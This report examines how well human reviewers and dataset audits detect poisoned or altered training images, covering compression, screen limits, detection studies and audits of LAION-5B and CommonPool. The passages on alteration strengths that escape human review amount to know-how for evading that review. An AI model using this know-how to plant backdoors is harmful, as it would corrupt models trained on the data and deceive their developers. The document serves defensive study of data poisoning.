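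The quality setting controls the step sizes. Many programs use the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which has a step of 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest. For quality settings of 50 or more, the most common encoding software multiplies these values by (200 − 2 × quality) ÷ 100. At quality 70 the multiplier is 0.6, so these two steps become about 10 and 59. Other programs may use different tables, so the same quality number doesn't always mean the same amount of compression.

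If each pixel's brightness randomly goes up or down by 8, the change is spread evenly over all 64 patterns, with a typical coefficient of 8 in each. The table below shows how often such a coefficient would stay nonzero after rounding in a block that was originally plain grey, assuming the coefficients follow a bell curve.

| Quality | Step for the coarsest pattern | Chance that a random coefficient survives | Step for the finest pattern | Chance that a random coefficient survives |
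|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 99 | Almost zero |
| 70 | 10 | 53% | 59 | 0.02% |
| 75 | 8 | 62% | 50 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 3 | 85% | 20 | 21% |

About 12 of the block's 64 coefficients would survive at quality 70, nearly all of them for coarse patterns. The annotator would see faint blotches in place of the fine grain. If the red, green and blue values had each changed independently by 8, fewer coefficients would survive, because the typical change in brightness would be only about 5.3 levels.

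A smooth change again survives largely intact. Making every pixel in the block 8 levels brighter adds 64 to the coefficient for even grey and nothing to the others. At quality 70, the encoder rounds 64 to 60, so the block comes out 7.5 levels brighter.

Unlike a grey block, real photographs already contain some of each pattern. Suppose the finest coefficient in a block of grass is 25. At quality 70, it would round to zero. If an alteration raises it to 33, it rounds up to 59, and the annotator sees a ripple nearly twice as strong as the one in the stored file. Compression can therefore exaggerate an alteration in a few blocks while removing it from many others.

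The effect is much smaller at high quality settings. According to Adobe's documentation, images saved at values above 90 are often indistinguishable from uncompressed ones. That judgement is about normal viewing, and someone who zooms in to look for faint grain might still see a difference.

### Screens and viewing distance

Even when a tool sends the original file, a large photograph may not fit on the screen at full size. A 4000 × 3000 photograph has 12 million pixels, while a 1920 × 1080 monitor has about 2 million, so the browser has to shrink the picture's width and height by a factor of nearly 3 to show all of it. A reviewer who zooms in until each image pixel has its own screen pixel can see at most 17 per cent of the picture at once, and has to move around to inspect the rest. Few annotators could do that in the one or two seconds they usually spend on an image.

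Viewing distance also limits what reviewers see. People with normal eyesight can make out high-contrast detail about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. On a 24-inch monitor with 1920 × 1080 pixels, each pixel is about 0.28 millimetres wide. From 60 centimetres away, it covers about 1.6 arcminutes, so a black pixel on a white background is visible. From more than about 95 centimetres, it covers less than one arcminute and begins to blend into its neighbours.

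Sharper screens have smaller pixels. On a 27-inch monitor with four times as many pixels, viewed from the same 60 centimetres, one pixel covers about 0.9 arcminutes. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres, it covers about 0.6 arcminutes. Browsers often compensate by using several screen pixels for each image pixel. Without this enlargement, a 32-pixel thumbnail on the 24-inch monitor would be about 9 millimetres high, roughly the size of a fingernail.

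Pixel-level changes are harder to see than black dots because they have little contrast. If a mid-grey area goes from 128 to 136, a standard monitor emits about 14 per cent more light from it. If shrinking the image reduces the change to 2 levels, the difference is about 3 per cent. In good conditions, people can distinguish two large, neighbouring patches that differ by about 1 per cent, but they need far more contrast to see detail one or two pixels wide. A random change of 8 levels may therefore be visible as grain in a clear sky but disappear in grass or gravel.

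The monitor can also hide detail. Glare and a low brightness setting reduce contrast, and some inexpensive screens can show only 64 levels of each colour instead of 256. These screens imitate the missing levels by mixing nearby ones, which adds a faint texture. Reviewers who work from home on their own equipment may see noticeably different pictures from the same file.

### The training copy changes too

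Training software also shrinks images, so the gap between what the reviewer and the model see may be smaller than it looks. A common procedure for ImageNet models reduces an image's shorter side to 256 pixels, then cuts out a 224 × 224 square. The resizing shrinks the 640 × 480 photograph by a factor of almost 1.9, which reduces a random change of 8 levels to about 4.3.

The alteration is therefore somewhat stronger in the model's input than in an annotator's grid of 48, where the typical change is 3 levels, and much stronger than in a curator's 32-pixel thumbnail. But a reviewer who opens the photograph at full size has more of the alteration on the screen than the model receives. If that reviewer still can't see it, the limit is human eyesight rather than the display.

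How closely the image a reviewer sees matches the one used in training depends on the model. Many newer vision-language models accept larger images, or several pieces of the same image, and so retain more detail. An image can also look different at different sizes, so a reviewer's approval of one version may not apply to another.

Training copies are often compressed as well. FFCV, a software library for loading training data quickly, lets users save images as JPEGs at a quality they choose. Lower quality makes the files smaller and loading faster. One option compresses only a random share of the images, and another compresses only those above a set size, so one training set can contain both compressed and uncompressed images.

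With some tools, the exported training copy can be worse than the uploaded file. Roboflow, which makes software for building image datasets, has converted PNG files to JPEG on export. In *How can i export raw images?*, 영군_김 complained on the company's forum that this slightly degraded the pictures. The reply confirmed that the system exported only JPEGs, and Jacob_Witt (2024) gave another user essentially the same answer in *Dataset export in png format*. A model trained on such an export may receive less of the original detail than it would from CVAT's export.

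Many web images have also been compressed before anyone collects them. ImageKit's *Quality optimization* describes an image-delivery service that, by default, reduces pictures with a quality above 80 to 80 before sending them to a site's visitors. If someone altered a picture before uploading it to such a site, the compression may have removed part of the alteration from the file that a dataset's curators download.

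A second round of compression may do little further damage. If a JPEG stores a coefficient of 60 with a step size of 10, saving it again with the same settings leaves the coefficient at 60. Saving it with a step size of 8 changes the coefficient to 56 or 64, the nearest multiples of 8. For the even-grey pattern, that shifts the brightness by only half a level. Resizing or cropping between the two rounds causes more loss because the new blocks no longer line up with the old ones.

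The gap is therefore likely to be widest when a curator trains on high-quality originals at high resolution but has people review thumbnails or heavily compressed copies. It may be small for a collection of ordinary web JPEGs that reviewers open at full size.

Compression also makes alterations harder to detect, even when the display copy and the stored file are similar. Heavily compressed JPEGs have visible edges between blocks and faint ripples around sharp outlines. These flaws can hide the traces of an alteration or look like tampering themselves. Reviewers who report every odd texture will raise many false alarms, but if they learn to dismiss such textures as compression, they may also dismiss a real alteration. Comparing the display copy with the stored file would often show whether the image was altered, but reviewers who have only the display copy can't do that.

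### From pixels to hit rates

These calculations show how much of an alteration reaches the screen, but they can't predict the hit rate, the share of altered images that reviewers flag. The relationship between the two may not be simple, because larger and sharper copies should make fine grain easier to see, while smaller copies may make broad patterns easier to see.

People see faint contrast best in patterns that repeat a few times per degree of the visual field. On the 24-inch monitor, viewed from 60 centimetres away, a faint ripple that repeats every 100 pixels comes to only about 0.4 repeats per degree. Shrinking the picture to a quarter of its width and height raises that to about 1.5, so a reviewer might notice the ripple in a thumbnail after missing it at full size. Thumbnails also let people compare many pictures at once, which could make an unusual one stand out.

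To measure these effects, researchers would have to tell reviewers to look for alterations, show them the same mixture of altered and unaltered images at several sizes and compression levels, and record the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each. CVAT's command-line tool can download a task's compressed frames, so the test could use the copies that annotators worked with.

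## How well do people recognise altered images when that is their whole task?

People miss many altered images even when they know a collection may contain them and have nothing else to look for. They catch about nine in ten images with plainly wrong labels, but results vary widely when only the pixels have changed. In one large experiment, experts did barely better than chance. In another, students noticed about half of the images with faint, noise-like changes and most of those with other changes.

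### Experts from labelling companies

The test closest to professional review comes from Zeng and colleagues. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as bird, cat and truck. They made 16 sets of 1,000 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different published method for every set. They changed only the labels in one set, only the images in five, and both in the other ten.

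The researchers then hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies. Three experts inspected each set, and no expert saw more than one, so that experience with one kind of poison could not affect the results for another. The experts saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

The experts caught 91.67 per cent of the images in which only the label was wrong and about 89 per cent of those in which both the label and the image had been changed. But they missed more than 86 per cent of the feature-only poisons, and picking out a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90 per cent. The experts flagged 9.13 per cent of the clean images.

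At these rates, an expert with a feature-only set would flag about 14 of the 100 altered images and 82 of the 900 clean ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged images would be altered, compared with 10 per cent if the expert chose at random.

The experts did about equally well whether or not the image had changed along with the label, which suggests that they were mostly reacting to the labels. The labels were also fairly easy to check, because the researchers gave each of the 100 poisoned images in the label-only set a wrong category at random, and a bird labelled "truck" is much more obvious than one breed of terrier labelled as another. Even so, the three experts caught 91.67 per cent of the wrong labels and approved 25 of the 300 they saw between them.

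That many misses can matter, depending on what the approved images are for. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether people could pick out a clean set for automatic defences to use as a reference. One such defence detected 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when all 100 reference images were clean, but only 3.11 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned. The experts were much better than automatic methods at finding label-changing poisons, but worse than most of those methods at finding feature-only poisons.

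### Students with and without the original image

Liu and colleagues gave a shorter task to many more people. They sent questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, reasoning that these students resemble the people who run AI systems. In six weeks they collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements.

The images came from six collections, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, traffic signs and house numbers. The researchers altered them with 20 published methods, half designed to plant a backdoor in a model and half to fool a model that has already been trained. Many of the images were therefore not poisoned, although the two kinds of alteration can look similar.

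Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images, in one of three conditions. In the first, students saw each image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. About one pair in ten was identical. In the second, they saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged whether each of 20 others was benign or suspicious. The third was the same as the second, but without the clean images.

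| What students could compare the image with | Altered images noticed | Clean images flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 91 seconds for 20 pairs |
| Three clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.46% | 66 seconds for 20 images |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | Not given |

These averages cover very different kinds of alteration. With clean samples for comparison, the share of altered images noticed ranged from 17.8 per cent for one method to 99.1 per cent for another. Students noticed about nine in ten images that had a visible patch added. Changes to a picture's overall look were much easier to see beside the original (72.9 per cent) than without it (about 50 per cent), because many of the altered pictures look natural on their own.

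Noise-like changes spread over the picture most closely resemble the pixel-level changes in many feature-only poisons. When these changes were meant to fool a trained model, students noticed 62.0 per cent of the altered images beside the originals and 49.4 per cent with only the clean samples. They noticed 70 to 80 per cent when the changes were meant to plant a backdoor. Liu and colleagues explain that the backdoor changes were stronger because a model has to learn the backdoor from them.

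Students with no reference noticed more altered images than students given clean samples, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. They were more suspicious, but not necessarily better at telling altered images from clean ones. The researchers had expected this group to do worst.

How often students flagged clean images also depended on the collection. For ImageNet photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5 per cent in all three conditions. The rate was higher for MNIST-M, which consists of handwritten digits blended with patches of photographs. Because these images look odd even when unaltered, seeing three clean samples reduced the rate from 48.8 to 30.3 per cent.

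### The crowd workers who answered at random

Liu and colleagues originally planned to run the tests on Mechanical Turk. They began with 200 side-by-side questionnaires at $0.50 each, open only to workers with more than 95 per cent of their earlier tasks approved. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones to check that workers were paying attention.

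The workers' answers were almost completely random. They called about half of the pairs different, whether the images were identical or completely different. The researchers stopped using the platform, citing cost and data quality, and pointed to reports of fraudulent workers and bots.

Low pay is not an obvious explanation, because a worker who took 91 seconds, the median time for students, would have earned nearly $20 an hour. The approval requirement was also about the same as the one that worked well for Engstrom and colleagues when they repeated ImageNet's labelling task.

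Without the control pairs, this trial might have looked like evidence that the alterations were invisible, because a reviewer who isn't looking can score as close to chance as one who sees no difference. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a more careful test with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. They saw two images in turn and had up to ten seconds to say whether they were completely identical. Every tenth pair was plainly different, to check that the workers were paying attention. For very small changes, the workers were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

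### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer's hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images flagged. A reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A reviewer who flags 84 per cent of altered images and 16 per cent of clean ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who flags the same percentage of both has a d′ of 0, whether that is 5 or 95 per cent.

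The formula assumes that every image looks odd to the reviewer to some degree, and that altered images look odder on average. The oddness of each kind of image follows a bell curve. The two curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer flags any image that seems odder than a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

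For the feature-only poisons that Zeng and colleagues tested, the hit rate was about 14 per cent and the false-alarm rate 9.13 per cent:

d′ = z(0.14) − z(0.0913) = −1.08 + 1.33 = 0.25.

For the noise-like changes that Liu and colleagues showed alongside clean samples:

d′ = z(0.494) − z(0.1246) = −0.02 + 1.15 = 1.1.

If reviewers were shown two pictures and told that exactly one was altered, a d′ of 0.25 would mean picking the altered one about 57 per cent of the time, and a d′ of 1.1 about 79 per cent. The same calculation gives rough values for the other results.

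| Study | Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Wrong label only | 91.67% | 9.13% | 2.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Wrong label and altered image | 89% | 9.13% | 2.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Feature-only poison | 14% | 9.13% | 0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues | All changes, beside the original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | All changes, with clean samples | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 |
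| Liu and colleagues | Noise-like changes, with clean samples | 49.4% | 12.46% | 1.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | All changes, no reference | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 |

Students with no reference caught more altered images than those with clean samples, but their d′ was lower (1.2 versus 1.5), so the extra hits came from a lower threshold for calling an image altered. The side-by-side figure is the least exact, because judging whether two pictures match is a different task from judging one picture and strictly needs a different formula.

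All these values are rough because the published rates are pooled. The 9.13 per cent false-alarm rate covers all 48 experts, but only 15 of them inspected feature-only poisons. The d′ for those 15 was 0 if they flagged 14 per cent of clean images, but nearly 0.6 if they flagged 5 per cent.

Averaging over people causes another error, because it lowers d′ when some reviewers are more cautious than others. Suppose one reviewer flags 80 per cent of altered images and 40 per cent of clean ones, while a more cautious colleague flags 20 per cent and 2.6 per cent. Each has a d′ of 1.1, but their average rates of 50 per cent and about 21 per cent give a d′ of only 0.8. The individual students and experts may therefore have been somewhat better than the table suggests.

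### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The gap between 0.25 and 1.1 is probably too wide for pooling alone to explain. The experiments also differed in several ways that could affect what people noticed.

The experts had to check both whether the image was clean and whether it fitted its label. Labelling companies mostly check labels, and an expert who saw a correct label may have moved on. The students had no labels to check and could concentrate on whether the image looked suspicious. Some of them already knew about attacks on AI models and may have had a better idea of what to look for.

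The experts also had less chance to learn what an alteration looked like. Each feature-only set contained a single kind of poison, so an expert who missed it at first might never have found an example to learn from. The students' images covered many kinds of alteration, some of them obvious. Finding an obvious one could have shown a student that the images had been altered, although it might also have made fainter changes seem normal by comparison.

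The experts' task was 50 times as long as the students'. At the students' pace of 3.3 seconds per image, 1,000 images would take 55 minutes, and attention may well drift in that time. Altered images made up a tenth of each expert's set, while about nine in ten pairs in the students' side-by-side test contained one. People who expect many altered images tend to call an image altered on weaker evidence, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. That can explain a difference in hit rates, but in theory it shouldn't change d′.

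Image size probably matters too. All of the experts' pictures came from CIFAR-10, in which even unaltered images look blurred and blocky when enlarged. Five of the students' six collections also consisted of small pictures, but the sixth, ImageNet, contained much larger photographs. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images fourfold and reduced the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels. The larger photographs led to fewer false alarms, but Liu and colleagues found that noise-like changes were harder to see in ImageNet's more complex photographs than in simple pictures with plain backgrounds.

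The strength of the changes doesn't obviously explain the gap. The students' noise-like images had a default limit of 8 levels out of 255, while at least one of the experts' feature-only sets had a limit of 16. The two studies also shared a method for making feature-only poisons. Liu and colleagues concluded that people can readily notice such poisons with or without a reference, which is almost the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found.

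Zeng and colleagues note that they tested only one collection and suggest studying the effects of resolution and subject matter. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to give both kinds of reviewer the same altered images and change one condition at a time. Until then, the low figure is probably the better guide for reviewers checking labels on very small images, and the higher figure for people who expect tampering in a short test.

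### How the size of the change affects what people see

A few smaller studies varied only the strength of the alteration. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through Prolific. The researchers chose ten bird photographs per person, each 224 by 224 pixels, and had the person judge five versions of each, for a total of 50 images. One version was unaltered. In the other four, pixel values had changed by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

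Before starting, participants saw an unaltered image beside one with the strongest change, then another pair with the weakest change to show how difficult the task could be. They mostly missed the small changes and almost always missed the smallest. Most people noticed changes of 4 levels, and more than 80 per cent noticed changes of 8.

The design may have made the stronger changes easier to catch. Participants saw the same bird several times, so they could compare versions from memory, which a dataset reviewer usually can't do. Four in five images were also altered, which encourages people to flag more. Redgrave and Czajka give the exact rates only in a chart, so d′ can't be calculated precisely. The result still shows that people have trouble detecting changes of one or two levels, even after a warning and brief training.

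Other tests gave quite different results for changes of the same size. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) presents a way to alter personal photographs so that AI image generators can't easily learn to imitate them. At each strength of alteration, 26 volunteers compared 30 pairs of high-resolution face photographs and said whether the first image was altered, the second was, or the two were the same.

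*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) concerns images that mislead vision-language models that are already trained. Participants judged 50 images one at a time, without the originals for comparison. Half of the images had been altered.

| Largest change, out of 255 | Bird photographs, judged singly | Faces, beside the original | Half-altered set of 50, judged singly |
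|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 levels | Mostly missed | Not tested | Not tested |
| 4 levels | Noticed by most people | 35% correct | Not tested |
| 8 levels | Over 80% noticed | 60.8% correct | 27.4% noticed |
| 16 levels | Not tested | 88.3% correct | 42% noticed |

Stronger changes were easier to see in every test, but hit rates at the same limit of 8 levels ranged from 27.4 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The type of change accounts for some of this variation. In a second test, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* had people choose the 20 most altered-looking pictures out of 40. All 40 had been altered at the same limit, and the share chosen ranged from about 30 to 84 per cent depending on the type of change.

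The face study treats its 35 per cent score at 4 levels as chance because there were three possible answers. This is questionable, since a volunteer who saw no difference could honestly answer "the same" every time and score zero. Some of the correct answers may have come from people who did see something. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers were "the same" and how many picked the original.

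Two of these studies tested alterations that the same researchers had developed to be hard to see, so their results may not hold for alterations in general. The same limitation applies to *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, in which 20 annotators, though warned, did no better than chance at finding the one altered image in each group of five.

### People who suspect a fault but not an attack

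Participants in the studies so far all knew they were looking for differences or signs of tampering. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) tested people who had a reason to inspect the images but had not been warned about an attack. They gave participants a description of a model and a selection of its training images, and asked them to work out why it was bad at telling cats from dogs. In the study's scenario, a third party had altered these images so that a person saw one animal while the model, working from a shrunken copy, received the other.

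The 78 people in the analysis were mostly students, with an average of 3.29 years' experience in computer science. The researchers chose images in which the alteration left strong traces, such as visible dots. On average, participants ranked the training images as the most likely cause of the problem, ahead of the model and its settings. But only 9 per cent noticed the noise in the images, and only two people said that someone had tampered with the images. Others suggested that the dogs looked too much like cats or that the sample was unrepresentative.

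The researchers then explained the attack and asked whether participants had considered one. Nearly half said they had, although only two had mentioned tampering in their written answers. Some may have had a vague suspicion that they didn't write down, but hindsight probably influenced what they said. For a developer who relies on reviewers to report tampering, the number who mentioned it in writing is more useful.

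After learning what traces to look for, participants took a short test with three altered images and four clean ones. On average, they flagged 57.29 per cent of the altered images and 37.11 per cent of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, again from pooled rates. People who had only just heard of such attacks flagged more of both the altered and the clean images than those who already knew about them. The explanation seems to have made them more suspicious, like the students who had no reference images.

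### Conditions that the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measured performance at the speed of ordinary annotation. The students who judged images with clean samples took a median of 3.3 seconds per image, including any time spent on instructions, while ImageNet-style grids allow 1.25 to 1.9 seconds. The students could also take longer over a difficult picture without losing pay. Nobody has published a comparable test in which people check for alterations while labelling the images.

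The researchers used questionnaires or purpose-built web pages rather than companies' labelling tools. Their results therefore don't show how many alterations people would notice in a compressed copy from CVAT or in a page of thumbnails.

Most of the pictures were also small. The bird pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, and those in the student questionnaires were at most 200 by 200. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as one of the bird pictures, and a reviewer would have to zoom in and move around the image to inspect it closely. The face study used high-resolution photographs, but volunteers could compare them with the originals.

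Altered images were far more common in these tests than they are likely to be in a real collection. When altered images are rare, reviewers get less practice at spotting them, and a larger share of their flags are false alarms. Among the single-image tests, Zeng and colleagues used the lowest share of altered images, at 10 per cent. The cat-and-dog quiz had three altered images in seven, and the bird test had four in five.

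A more realistic test would need many more judgements, but it need not be very expensive. If one image in 1,000 is altered, measuring a hit rate to within about five percentage points would take about 400 judgements of altered images, and so 400,000 judgements in all. At 1.9 seconds each, that is about 210 hours of work, or roughly $1,900 at $9 an hour.

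## How much of a web-scale corpus has anyone looked at?

People have looked at very little of any public web-scale corpus. In the audits that give figures, they viewed at most a few thousand images from collections of millions or billions. Software selected most of those images by their content or the text attached to them. No published audit appears to have searched a web-scale corpus for pixel-level changes.

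### From web crawl to dataset

LAION-5B has had more outside scrutiny than most web-scale image datasets. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and Stability AI used parts of it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) gives its size as more than 5.85 billion entries. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel, who led a study of the dataset at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described how LAION put it together.

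Like CommonPool, LAION-5B started from image links and alt-text in Common Crawl's archive of the web. Software used a model to check whether each picture matched its text and dropped pairs that didn't, such as a picture of an ant with text describing a fruit. Other models estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe for work or to carry a watermark. LAION then published the links and alt-text with these estimates, but not the pictures.

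None of these steps requires a person to look at a picture. Curators look at images mainly when they set up or test a filter. For a cleaned version of the dataset, LAION (2024) inspected images from earlier snapshots to choose a cut-off for the "unsafe" estimate. The inspection suggested that dropping everything above 0.45 would remove most of the sexual content. Software then applied this cut-off to the whole collection and removed 176 million entries.

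A filter that nobody checks closely can fail for simple reasons. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION had tried to exclude child sexual abuse material (CSAM) partly with keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model doesn't really recognise. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a post on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had filtered one of its collections for CSAM. A LAION member replied that it was impossible to filter every example "short of hiring people to review each image" and making the automatic detector foolproof.

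These datasets consist of links, so their contents also change after release. When Hong and colleagues downloaded part of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links failed, though all had worked about two years earlier. Some pictures had disappeared, and some websites blocked the download software. Thiel found that about 30 per cent of the LAION-5B links he checked were dead. Later auditors can't see those pictures, even though someone may already have trained a model on them.

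### The newest audits

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), the most recent audit, examined new captions for CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images. Seven unpaid volunteers compared individual claims in the captions with the pictures. They judged that the picture supported the claim in 78.4 per cent of 111 cases from the project's own captions, and in 70.2 per cent of 47 cases from captions by LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model. They were uncertain in about a fifth of cases. Even if each of the 158 judgements concerned a different picture, the volunteers would have seen only about one CC12M image in 76,000.

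A far larger search probably involved no human viewing. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026) reports that Amazon spent 2025 scanning data it had gathered to train its models. Its software computed a hash of each file, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. Amazon removed the matches before training and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child abuse material.

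It is hard to tell what Amazon found. The company said it deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* counts 380,000 reports in the first half of the year and argues that at this volume they were probably automatic, with nobody checking for false matches. NCMEC told her that the reports didn't include the file or even its hash. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they also search their training data, but none of them said how many images people view.

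People did much more of the checking in the CommonPool audit by Hong and colleagues. They downloaded the smallest version, a random 0.1 per cent of the collection with 12.8 million entries. Software read any text in the pictures, searched it and the captions for names and keywords, and listed the websites the pictures came from. The researchers then looked at the matches by hand. These are three of their searches:

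| What the software selected | Images that people checked | What they confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures containing terms such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,634 | 805 legible résumés or letters that didn't look fake, 168 of which they traced to a person online |
| Pictures in which Amazon's face detector found a face and CommonPool's did not | 1,445 | 854 with real human faces |
| Pictures from sites in children's privacy schemes | 315 | 14 with a child's face |

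Together these come to 5,394 images, or about one in 2.4 million of CommonPool's total. The team also looked at other matches, such as possible passports and bank cards. It did not label another 14,000 or so possible résumés, which it had found through their captions, because there were too many.

Without human checks, the audit would have overstated how often faces and personal information appeared. Of the 1,445 pictures in which only Amazon's detector had found a face, 357 showed drawings or cartoons and 234 showed no face. The software for finding personal information also tended to mistake random strings of digits for account or identity numbers.

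The researchers could also scale up their counts because they had started from random samples. The 854 missed faces came from 100,000 randomly chosen pictures. Applied to 12.8 billion entries, that rate gives about 109 million pictures, and the researchers put the true number between 100 and 119 million. The estimate measures how common missed faces are, but it doesn't identify every picture that contains one.

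### How outside audits changed LAION-5B

In 2024, Hye Jung Han of the campaign group Human Rights Watch looked for identifiable photographs of children in LAION-5B. Scripps News reports that she found 170 of Brazilian children and 190 of Australian children. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

Human Rights Watch later stated that Han had reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset. That is fewer than 5,850 entries, so at least 3 per cent of what she reviewed was identifiable photographs of Australian children. A random sample of the web would almost certainly contain a far smaller share, which suggests that she searched where such pictures were likely to be. Her counts therefore prove that the dataset contained these photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how many more it contains.

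Human Rights Watch says that LAION confirmed that the Brazilian photographs were in its dataset and promised to remove them. LAION later wrote that only some of the 399 links it had received from the group led to private information, but that it had removed every match as a precaution.

In the best-known audit of LAION-5B, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) set out to measure how much child abuse material the dataset contained. The law shaped his method because it bars ordinary researchers from looking for such images and requires them to report any they come across. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content.

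The researchers first took the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe. They submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images, and sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff were allowed to view the pictures and could discard false matches. The researchers then searched the dataset for entries with content similar to the confirmed ones and ran these through PhotoDNA too. In one segment, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. To look for abuse images that might not be on any list of known ones, they used a classifier and sent its top-rated results to the Canadian centre.

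404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The suspected images made up about one entry in 1.8 million, so they would have been very hard to find by browsing.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had given it 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed hashes for its own entries in 2023, after a study of dataset poisoning, so it could compare the lists without opening any suspect links. It found and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that outsiders had validated.

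LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, partly because many of the links were probably dead, and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. But IT World Canada reports that the Stanford researchers had called their own, smaller count a "significant undercount". Both can be right, because LAION's bound applies only to pictures already on the lists. The hashes it used also match only exact copies, so resizing or recompressing a picture prevents a match. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

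Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues examined the alt-text in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports hateful and aggressive language in both, with a worse problem in the larger collection. The datasets' creators had analysed the pictures but not this text. For a companion paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the researchers also tested models trained on the two collections and found racist stereotyping, particularly of Black men. Software can do most of an audit of alt-text, since it can search billions of captions without anyone opening the pictures.

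Although people viewed so few images, these audits produced evidence to support the rumours about LAION-5B. That evidence kept the dataset, which has more than five billion entries, out of circulation for eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the clean-up, and that the company Runway withdrew an older version of Stable Diffusion at about the same time. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also found abuse images in a smaller dataset that had been available since 2019, and got them taken down. These results are strong reasons to keep auditing, even if removing the images doesn't undo what models have already learned from them.

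These audits also depended on public data. Human Rights Watch points out that Han could do her work only because LAION's dataset was open, and that outsiders do not examine the collections companies keep private. A company may have looked at far more of its own images than any auditor has, or it may not have looked at any.

### Searches for tampering

In most of these audits, someone decided what kind of content to look for, software narrowed the collection to a list of candidates, and people checked some of the list. The CC12M volunteers instead worked from a sample of claims, and Amazon apparently had no human check. But all of the audits looked for something a person could describe in words, such as a passport, a child's face, an insult or a caption that doesn't match its picture.

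Such searches have little chance of finding a feature-only poison, because its caption fits and the picture may be as ordinary as a dog on a lawn. It won't appear on a list of abuse images. PhotoDNA is designed to treat slightly altered copies of a picture as the same picture, which helps find abuse images but doesn't reveal the alteration. Since the search won't select the poisoned image, the people who check the results never see it.

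*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) is the nearest thing to an audit for tampering. It examined CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, using a model trained to match pictures with captions. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content normally end up close together. Software ranked the pictures by how isolated each one was compared with its nearest neighbours, and the researchers looked at the top-ranked ones.

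The researchers found many placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", still attached to the captions of the missing pictures. They also found 798 very similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03 per cent of the collection. They suspected that models had learned the cake as an accidental backdoor, and they recovered a corresponding pattern from their own model and from a public one that others had trained on CC12M.

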